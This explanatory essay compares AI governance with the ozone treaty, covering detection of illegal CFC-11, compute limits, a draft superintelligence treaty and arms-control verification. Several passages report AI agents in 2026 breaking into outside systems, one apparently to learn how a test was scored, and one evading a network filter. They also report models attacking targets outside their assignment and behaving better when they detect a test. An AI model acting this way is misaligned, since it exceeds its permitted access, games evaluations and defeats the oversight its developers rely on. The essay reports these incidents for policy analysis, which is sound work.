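| Loss of control | Models have become better at telling a test from real use and at exploiting loopholes in tests | Whether it is likely, and how soon it could happen |
| Jobs | Little effect on total employment so far, with some decline for young workers in exposed occupations | How many jobs AI will eventually replace |

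The report judged that AI systems at the time lacked the abilities needed to escape human control, though they were improving in relevant ways. It describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, in which a rule made too early may be useless or harmful, while proof may come too late to help. The ozone negotiators faced the same problem.

Experts on AI disagree more deeply than the ozone scientists did. Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to human extinction or something equally bad. Many others thought the chance was much smaller. Experts also disagree about timing. In June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that its median expert expected AI to outperform nearly all professionals at mostly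 non-physical work in 2050, assuming that it does so this century. A month earlier, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark had estimated a roughly 60% chance that an AI system would build its own successor without human help by the end of 2028.

The Academy's estimates of ozone loss differed by a factor of up to eight, but the scientists agreed on the basic theory and on which reaction rates they needed to measure. Researchers have no comparable theory of how a capable AI system comes to pursue harmful goals, so a cautious researcher and a sceptical one may look at the same test result and both keep their opinions.

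Most of the evidence about the gravest AI risks comes from capability tests. In September 2026, for example, the UK's AI Security Institute reported on simulated cyber exercises with an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to The Next Web. With OpenAI's protective filters switched off, the model attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier model. The test shows that such behaviour is possible, but estimating the harm would also require knowing how often customers give the model similar tasks, how well the filters work and how many real systems are vulnerable.

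A measured loss of ozone is stronger evidence than an AI capability test because the harm has already begun. Once scientists knew how much ozone had gone, they could calculate the extra ultraviolet radiation from physics and estimate the extra cancers from medical studies. A capability test is more like the laboratory chemistry of 1974, which showed what chlorine could do to ozone before anyone had seen it happen in the stratosphere. Regulators were right to take that chemistry seriously, but the forecasts they derived from it were sometimes too high and sometimes too low.

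Tests can also miss a danger. A good result is weak evidence of safety if the model detects that it is being tested and behaves better than it would in use. Companies also sometimes have to make two judgements from the same evidence. In June 2026 Anthropic said that its Mythos 5 model, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but concluded that the model had not reached the company's threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons.

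### Have the incidents of 2026 acted as warning events?

A warning event is a visible harm or discovery, such as the ozone hole, that makes a predicted danger credible to the public and governments. The best candidates for AI are several incidents in 2026 in which AI agents accessed outside computer systems without permission while developers were testing or training them.

In the most serious incident, in July, agents that OpenAI was supposed to have isolated from one another broke into Hugging Face. METR investigated and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. It thought the attack mainly served to find out how the test was scored. Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, and later reported a fourth case. In September, an OpenAI agent got around a network filter during training and contacted an outside chatbot.

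People who fear loss of control see in these incidents systems that pursued goals by harmful means nobody had asked for, while sceptics see poor computer security, which they think the companies can fix. The September incident is some evidence against the sceptics, because it happened after OpenAI had strengthened its precautions. But OpenAI noticed and stopped that training run, and none of the incidents showed that a system could survive for long once its developer tried to shut it down.

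The companies changed what they were doing:

- **OpenAI** paused part of its training for two weeks in August and held back its largest planned run until the end of that month. After the September incident it stopped other training and use of its most capable models with access to tools, until it had more safeguards.
- **Anthropic** halted cyber tests by outside organisations and suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks.

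Some leaders of these companies also called for common limits. The pauses are better evidence that the incidents worked as a warning, because the companies lost time by pausing.

Governments had done less by early October 2026. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI. The Federal Trade Commission, an American consumer protection agency, was investigating several AI companies, but Axios reported that its investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the July attack. President Trump continued to oppose binding rules and chose a voluntary accord with the companies. In Britain, a government update on AI listed no bill on frontier models. A week later, a parliamentary committee asked for a comprehensive AI law. The planned channel between the United States and China for reporting AI incidents is the most direct international response, though it does not limit what either country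 may build.

It is too soon to say that the AI incidents failed as a warning. Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol 28 months after the discovery of the ozone hole was published, and they had already been negotiating about ozone for years. The danger from the ozone hole was also easier to understand than the danger from AI. The hole came back every spring, independent scientists could measure it, and people knew that a thinner ozone layer would cause more skin cancer. Nobody is known to have died in the AI incidents, and most of the records belong to the companies.

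### Thirteen years compared with four months

Molina and Rowland published their paper in June 1974, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol 13 years and three months later. The danger was growing slowly compared with AI. According to Resources, world use of CFCs rose by about 10% a year until 1974, which means it doubled roughly every seven years. Spray-can boycotts and bans then reduced use for a time. When use rose again in the 1980s, it grew by only several percent a year, according to the National Academies.

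METR measures AI progress by the length of the tasks that a model can complete half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need for them. It estimates that GPT-4 could do tasks of about three and a half minutes in 2023, and Claude Opus 4.6 tasks of about 12 hours in February 2026. In January 2026, METR calculated that this length had doubled about every three months since 2024. Later estimates by the UK's AI Security Institute and by Anthropic put the doubling time at about four months.

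At that rate, the length of tasks that models can do would double seven times in the 28 months between the discovery of the ozone hole and the treaty. If models could do one hour of skilled work at the start, they could do 128 hours by the end, or more than three working weeks. Even under the treaty's faster procedure, the adjustments that governments adopted in London in June 1990 did not come into force until the following March, by which time the length of tasks would have quadrupled.

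Such calculations have limits. METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable because its tests contain too few tasks of that length. The tasks are mainly in software, and a model's danger does not rise in proportion to how long it can work without help. Progress could also slow, as some researchers expect, but regulators can't plan on that. A law that specifies particular tests may be out of date before it takes effect.

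Evidence about AI can also arrive faster. Scientists needed more than two years after the discovery of the ozone hole to establish its cause, while METR published its findings about the July attack within seven weeks. A company can stop a training run the same day, whereas CFC makers had to build new factories. AI's speed is therefore less of a problem for regulators who already have access to the companies and the power to order a halt than for those who must first pass a law.

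### Why ozone can recover, and which AI harms may not

The ozone layer can recover by itself because sunlight constantly makes new ozone from ordinary oxygen. Natural reactions constantly destroy some of it, and chlorine speeds up the destruction. When the chlorine declines, ozone returns to roughly its earlier level. Governments could therefore make mistakes, such as allowing HCFCs for decades, and correct them later without permanent damage to the ozone layer, although the correction came too late for people who developed skin cancer in the meantime.

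Some harms from AI are easier to repair than ozone loss, and others may be impossible to repair.

| Harm | What people could do afterwards |
|---|---|
| A company's chatbot gives dangerous advice | Correct or withdraw the model within hours |
| An AI agent breaks into a computer system | Restore the system, though stolen information stays stolen |
| A company publishes a model that later proves dangerous | Improve defences, because nobody can recall the copies |
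| Someone uses AI to make and release a pathogen | Develop vaccines and treatments, after many people may have died |
| People permanently lose control of AI systems | Perhaps nothing |

This affects how much evidence a regulator should demand. If a company can withdraw a faulty chatbot within hours, it makes sense to wait for complaints before acting. For a pathogen or a permanent loss of control, a government could use a standard like the one in the 1977 American law and act once it can reasonably anticipate the harm.

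Early limits can also cause irreversible harm. If a restriction delays a medicine by two years, some patients who would have lived will die. A government has to weigh the deaths from a delay against the chance of a disaster, which experts put anywhere from almost zero to more than 10%.

The 1974 warning about CFCs came too late to prevent the Antarctic ozone hole, but scientists expect the ozone layer to recover. An equally late warning about AI would help only if people could still withdraw the model or repair the damage.

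## Whether violations can be detected and punished

Even if governments agreed on strict limits in time, the limits could fail if a member secretly broke them. In the 2010s, someone violated the Montreal Protocol's ban on CFC-11 for several years. Scientists noticed because the amount of the gas in the air was falling more slowly than it should have under the ban. A forbidden AI model would leave no such trace, so advocates of an AI treaty propose counting and monitoring the chips used to train models.

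### How scientists detected illegal CFC-11

By 2010 governments had officially ended CFC production, apart from exempted uses. CFC-11 still leaked from old insulating foam, but less remained in the foam each year, so emissions should have kept falling. *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2018) compared this expectation with air samples from remote sites around the world. The concentration of CFC-11 fell by 2.1 parts per trillion a year between 2002 and 2012, but by only 1.0 a year from mid-2015 to mid-2017.

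Scientists can calculate emissions from such figures because they know roughly how fast the gas breaks down. Natural processes remove about 2% of it from the air each year, according to the Associated Press (2018). Suppose they remove 100,000 tonnes in a year. If the total in the air falls by 50,000 tonnes, new emissions must have been 50,000 tonnes. If it falls by only 35,000 tonnes, emissions must have been 65,000.

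Using a more detailed version of this calculation, Montzka's team estimated emissions of 54,000 ± 3,000 tonnes a year for 2002–2012 and 67,000 ± 3,000 for 2014–2016, an increase of 13,000 ± 5,000.

The slower decline could also have had a natural cause. If less air had circulated through the stratosphere, sunlight would have destroyed less CFC-11. Two other observations showed that this could not be the whole explanation:

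- **The two hemispheres:** Most emissions come from the Northern Hemisphere, and the air takes about a year to mix across the equator. After 2012 the difference in CFC-11 between north and south grew by 50%. In computer simulations with constant emissions, it did not grow.
- **Hawaii:** Every autumn, some of the air reaching the Mauna Loa Observatory carries industrial gases from eastern Asia. Only after 2012 did CFC-11 rise and fall together with those gases.

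The simulations suggested that changes in atmospheric circulation might account for up to half of the calculated increase in emissions. Old foam was an unlikely source of the rest, because it would have had to leak twice as fast as 15 years earlier. If demolition of old buildings were the cause, emissions should have risen first in rich countries, but American emissions fell between 2008 and 2014. Montzka and colleagues concluded that somebody was probably making CFC-11 without reporting it.

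Samples from remote sites could not show where the extra CFC-11 was coming from. *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park and colleagues, 2019) used measurements from Gosan in South Korea and the Japanese island of Hateruma, which pollution from China reaches before it has dispersed. The researchers explain in Dialogue Earth that they used weather data to simulate how the plumes had travelled. Eastern China emitted about 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014 to 2017 than in 2008 to 2012, give or take 3,000. The increase came mainly from in and around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei, and it explained at least 40 to 60% of the global rise. The stations were too far from other possible sources to locate the rest.

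The measurements also could not show which industry was responsible. The University of Bristol's *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions* mentions earlier reports by the campaign group Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA) and the New York Times that Chinese foam manufacturers were still using CFC-11. Identifying those responsible required investigators on the ground as well as air samples.

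Chinese authorities inspected factories and closed some illegal plants. Between 2018 and 2019, global emissions fell by 18,000 tonnes, give or take 6,000, to about 52,000 tonnes, close to their level before the rise. Eastern China accounted for roughly 60% of the fall, give or take 30 percentage points.

Publicity probably helped reduce production, but it may not explain the whole decline. Emissions of related chemicals suggest that production in eastern China was already falling in 2017 or 2018, and Montzka's team did not publish until May 2018. Chinese inspectors also found much less illegal production than the air measurements implied, so some producers may have stopped before anyone caught them.

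*More to offer from the Montreal protocol* (Perry, Nickson and colleagues, 2024) cites estimates that the unexpected emissions from 2012 to 2019 totalled 120,000 to 440,000 tonnes, and that manufacturers sealed a further 146,000 to 1.3 million tonnes into foam. The foam will leak for decades, so some of the damage is still to come. The ranges are wide because air samples measure emissions rather than production.

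### What government reports missed

Governments had reported almost no CFC-11 production since 2006. The treaty's formal non-compliance procedure starts from such reports, and nobody has to check them independently. According to the Environmental Investigation Agency's 2024 briefing *Maximising the Montreal Protocol's Potential for Urgent Global Climate Action*, the Implementation Committee considers production only when a government reports exceeding its limit. The committee therefore never considers production at a secret factory.

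The briefing names other weaknesses. Whistleblowers cannot start a case, though they can under some other treaties. Governments do not have to report illegal trade, and only 49 parties had reported any since 2002. The treaty's records showed seizures of about 2,300 tonnes of illegal chemicals over that period, while the EIA counted nearly 6,300 tonnes, mostly from news reports. Governments had also agreed to consider the non-compliance procedure again by the end of 2003, but had not done so 20 years later. The EIA campaigns for stricter rules, but the Ozone Secretariat had also told governments about many of these gaps.

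More monitoring stations would be a cheap way to improve detection. The Conversation (2019) pointed out that the CFC-11 case exposed shortcomings in the networks that detect regional emissions. A station that analyses the air every two hours can pick up emissions from roughly 1,000 miles away. Each station costs about $460,000 to $1.2 million, according to the EIA, which is small beside the Multilateral Fund's budget, but governments have yet to agree on terms for new ones. If an illegal factory opened far from any station, scientists might see the world total rise without being able to identify the country responsible.

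Measuring a problem does not always lead to a solution. Perry and colleagues report that emissions of HFC-23, an under-reported greenhouse gas, were about eight times higher than expected in 2020, and six years later governments were still asking for more analysis.

### Why CFC-11 was unusually easy to catch

CFC-11 has no natural source, stays in the air for about 50 years and spreads around the world, so scientists can collect evidence of emissions outside the country responsible, without its government's permission. Separate networks took measurements, so nobody had to trust a single laboratory.

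Ending legal production also made violations easier to detect, because emissions could then come only from old products or from violations. The 13,000-tonne increase that scientists detected was less than 4% of what the world had emitted each year in the late 1980s. It would have been much harder to notice if governments had still allowed large-scale production in 2013.

Even so, the first published account of the rise came more than five years after it began. The ozone layer could survive that delay, but a developer might need only a few months to train a forbidden AI model.

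### Counting compute

A large data centre is hard to hide because it uses a lot of electricity and gives off heat. But it uses electricity and gives off heat whether it is training a new model, running an existing one or simulating the weather. The finished model is a computer file. A regulator therefore can't learn from outside what a developer has made, but can try to limit the compute used to make it.

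Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip in 2025, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second in training under fairly good conditions. A developer would need about 13,000 of them to complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, and a regulator has a reasonable chance of finding that many.

The number of operations needed to train a model of a given capability falls as researchers find more efficient training methods. If efficiency improves threefold a year, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today will need 10²⁶ ÷ 3², or about 1.1 × 10²⁵, in two years. A law with a fixed limit of 10²⁶ would then no longer cover models as capable as those it once did, a weakness that DeepSeek R1 exposed in SB 1047.

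Nobody knows the rate of improvement precisely. The threefold figure comes from a 2024 analysis of language models by Anson Ho and colleagues, who estimated that the compute needed to reach a given performance halves about every eight months. Their 95% range was 5 to 14 months, or a 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold improvement a year. Dario Amodei of Anthropic guessed about fourfold a year in January 2025. Ho's team used models released up to 2023, so the present rate may be different.

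The table shows how many H100s a developer would need to match today's run of 10²⁶ operations, again in 90 days.

| Years from now | 1.8-fold a year | 3-fold a year | 5.3-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13,000 | 13,000 | 13,000 |
| 2 | 4,000 | 1,400 | 460 |
| 4 | 1,200 | 160 | 16 |
| 6 | 380 | 18 | 1 |

After six years, inspectors would still be looking for a small data centre at the slowest rate of progress, but for a single chip at the fastest. The calculation ignores improvements in chips, which would further reduce the number needed. It also assumes steady progress, but a single invention can reduce the compute needed by as much as several years of such progress. Ho's team estimated that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced it about sevenfold.

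A regulator can lower the compute limit each year to keep up, but then has to inspect more and more computers that people use for harmless work. A market in compute permits would face the same difficulty. Training compute is also an incomplete measure, because a developer can get better answers from a finished model by letting it compute for longer on each question.

### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's scheme

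The most detailed plan for dealing with these problems is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Aaron Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It contains a draft treaty that the United States and China would lead. The treaty combines limits on training with three kinds of control meant to stop countries from evading those limits.

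**Training limits.** The rules depend on the size of the run:

| Operations | Rule |
|---|---|
| Less than 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors on site must approve the run, and developers may use only listed techniques |
| More than 10²⁴ | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |

Developers could keep using existing models but could not train them further with more than 10²³ operations. The ban is strict enough that DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model from late 2024 that took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, would have been illegal.

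Within 120 days, each country would have to move every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s into a facility it has declared to the treaty's technical body. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would be affected. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴, so a large secret training run on a group small enough to be exempt would be impractical. Countries would update their registers every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Inspectors would also follow new chips from the factory to the data centre.

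To check how chips are used, inspectors would work inside the declared data centres. They could install cameras, measure power and network traffic, and rerun a sample of the declared jobs to see whether the results match. They could also require slow cables between chips. Chips have to exchange far more data to train a model than to run a finished one, so slow cables would prevent training but still allow finished models to run. If inspectors could not tell what a group of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch those chips off.

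The treaty proposed by Scher's team would ban or supervise research that makes general AI models more capable or cheaper to train, along with research on better AI chips and on training methods that could escape monitoring. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the most important work. Officials from the United States and China would interview these researchers, track where they work, and place auditors in some organisations.

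The rest of the scheme depends on the research ban. Scher and colleagues expect that if training kept getting three times cheaper every year, only draconian monitoring could work for more than a few years, because ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous.

### How well could the scheme work?

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) call the numerical limits in their proposed treaty guesses and say the political will for it does not yet exist. They think intelligence agencies could probably find a data centre with 10,000 H100 chips, but are unsure about one with 1,000 and expect great difficulty below 100. The most secure way of monitoring chips remotely would take two to five years to develop, so inspectors would at first have to work on site. In the version published that July, they still believe the treaty would be technically sufficient if governments introduced it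 today, but warn that advances in AI could make it less effective.

The research ban is the hardest part to enforce. A researcher can work out a better training method on a whiteboard or an ordinary laptop and describe it in a short message. Interviews might reveal a large secret project, because somebody in it would probably talk, but three people could easily keep a good idea secret. The ban would also require governments to watch law-abiding scientists and decide what they may teach or publish. Many people would object to this even if the ban worked.

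The draft gives foreign inspectors less access to sensitive sites, such as military and intelligence data centres, because no government would let a rival walk freely around its codebreaking computers. But a government that wanted to cheat would probably do it at one of these sites. The alternative is to demand full access, which neither the United States nor China is likely to accept.

The scheme also concentrates on new models. The proposal said in August 2025 that it was not obvious that running existing models could speed up the creation of superintelligence much. Models have become far more capable since then. If a model already on sale can do useful AI research, inspectors would also have to check what people ask it to do, which is much harder than checking whether chips are training a new model.

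The United States and China could each block changes to the rules. The head of the technical body could lower the training limit in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both governments approved it. Under the Montreal Protocol, by contrast, no single government can stop the others from tightening the limits on CFCs.

These objections apply less to a more modest treaty that covered only runs with tens of thousands of chips, which would need far fewer inspections and no surveillance of researchers. Such a treaty would probably catch the largest violations for a few years, but it would not stop progress in AI for the decades that Scher's team want.

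### What inspectors have achieved under security treaties

Scher and colleagues borrow many of their methods from arms control, where inspectors have worked on hostile governments' territory since the 1980s. The inspectors' results depended heavily on what they had to look for.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned a whole class of American and Soviet missiles, and the two countries destroyed more than 2,600 of them. For 13 years, each side could keep inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories, where they weighed large vehicles on their way out and could sometimes X-ray them. The inspectors did not need to enter the factory because a missile is big and has a recognisable shape. American intelligence later detected what it considered a violation, and the United States accused Russia of testing a new missile that broke the treaty. Russia denied this, and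 diplomatic pressure did not persuade it to stop. The treaty ended in 2019, 18 years after the inspections did.

The START I treaty of 1991, which limited long-range nuclear weapons, led to hundreds of inspections in its first few years. The two sides also shared nearly all the data their missiles transmitted during test flights. An AI developer could similarly hand over records of its chips' activity, although a computer log would be easier to falsify than a missile flight that the other side can watch on radar.

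The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities, using about 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. But inspecting declared sites can miss hidden ones. In the 1980s its inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared facilities while the government pursued a secret weapons programme, much of it elsewhere. The programme was discovered only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. In 1992, inspectors analysed samples from North Korea and found signs that it had produced more plutonium than it admitted. As with CFC-11, physical evidence contradicted the government's report. Detection did not stop North Korea from leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty and, in 2006, testing a nuclear bomb.

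Countries have declared 97 production sites under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and inspectors have confirmed the destruction of most of them. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention has no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then ran a huge secret programme for about two decades. Biological weapons are the more worrying comparison for AI research, because a laboratory that makes them can look like one that makes vaccines.

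When violations are hard to detect, governments have sometimes banned only what they could check. The 1963 test ban treaty covered nuclear explosions in the air, in space and under water, but not underground, where they were difficult to detect. The countries with nuclear weapons went on testing underground for decades, so the treaty reduced fallout without stopping the development of new weapons. An AI treaty that limited large training runs and left research alone might have a similar result.

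### Aid, pressure and force

When a country misses its ozone targets, other governments usually respond with aid and a plan for meeting them. They did not suspend China's trading rights over CFC-11, and they did not need to. The factories were breaking Chinese law as well as the treaty, and the Chinese government had little reason to protect small foam makers at the cost of its reputation. Once it knew what was happening, it could send its own police and inspectors.

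An AI violation might be similar if a small company trained a model in secret. The outcome would be different if the violator were a government laboratory, or a company its government was counting on to overtake a rival, because that government would have strong reasons to deny the evidence and obstruct the inspectors.

Scher's team propose some rewards for complying with the treaty. Members could keep large groups of chips, buy new ones and go on using existing AI models, while countries outside the treaty would have trouble getting any chips. Governments could also pay researchers whom the treaty put out of work. An international centre set a precedent in 1994 when it began giving former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work, partly so that they wouldn't sell their knowledge abroad.

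If a country broke the rules, the other members would begin with diplomacy, economic sanctions and visa bans. If these failed, they could take direct steps to disrupt the project. The draft notes that chips are easier to watch, and in a crisis to destroy, when they are kept in a few known places. The ozone treaty contains nothing like this. An attack on a data centre in a country with nuclear weapons could start a war that killed more people than most AI accidents would.

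Such penalties would also require much better evidence. The first estimate of illegal CFC-11 emissions had an uncertainty of nearly 40% and might have been twice the true figure. That was enough to justify an investigation, because a mistake would have led to little more than some unnecessary factory inspections in China. A government deciding whether to bomb a data centre would need to be almost certain that it was training a forbidden model rather than, for example, forecasting the weather. It would also have to decide quickly, since a run on 13,000 chips could finish in 90 days, and economic sanctions rarely work that fast.

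Chips with a remote off switch would be a safer way to stop a violation. The draft treaty allows for this possibility, and inspectors could switch the chips back on if they had made a mistake. But the decision to switch them off would rest with a council that acts only by consensus, and its first members are the United States and China, the two leading AI powers. Either country could therefore veto a shutdown of its own projects, although the council could still shut down a secret project in a smaller country.
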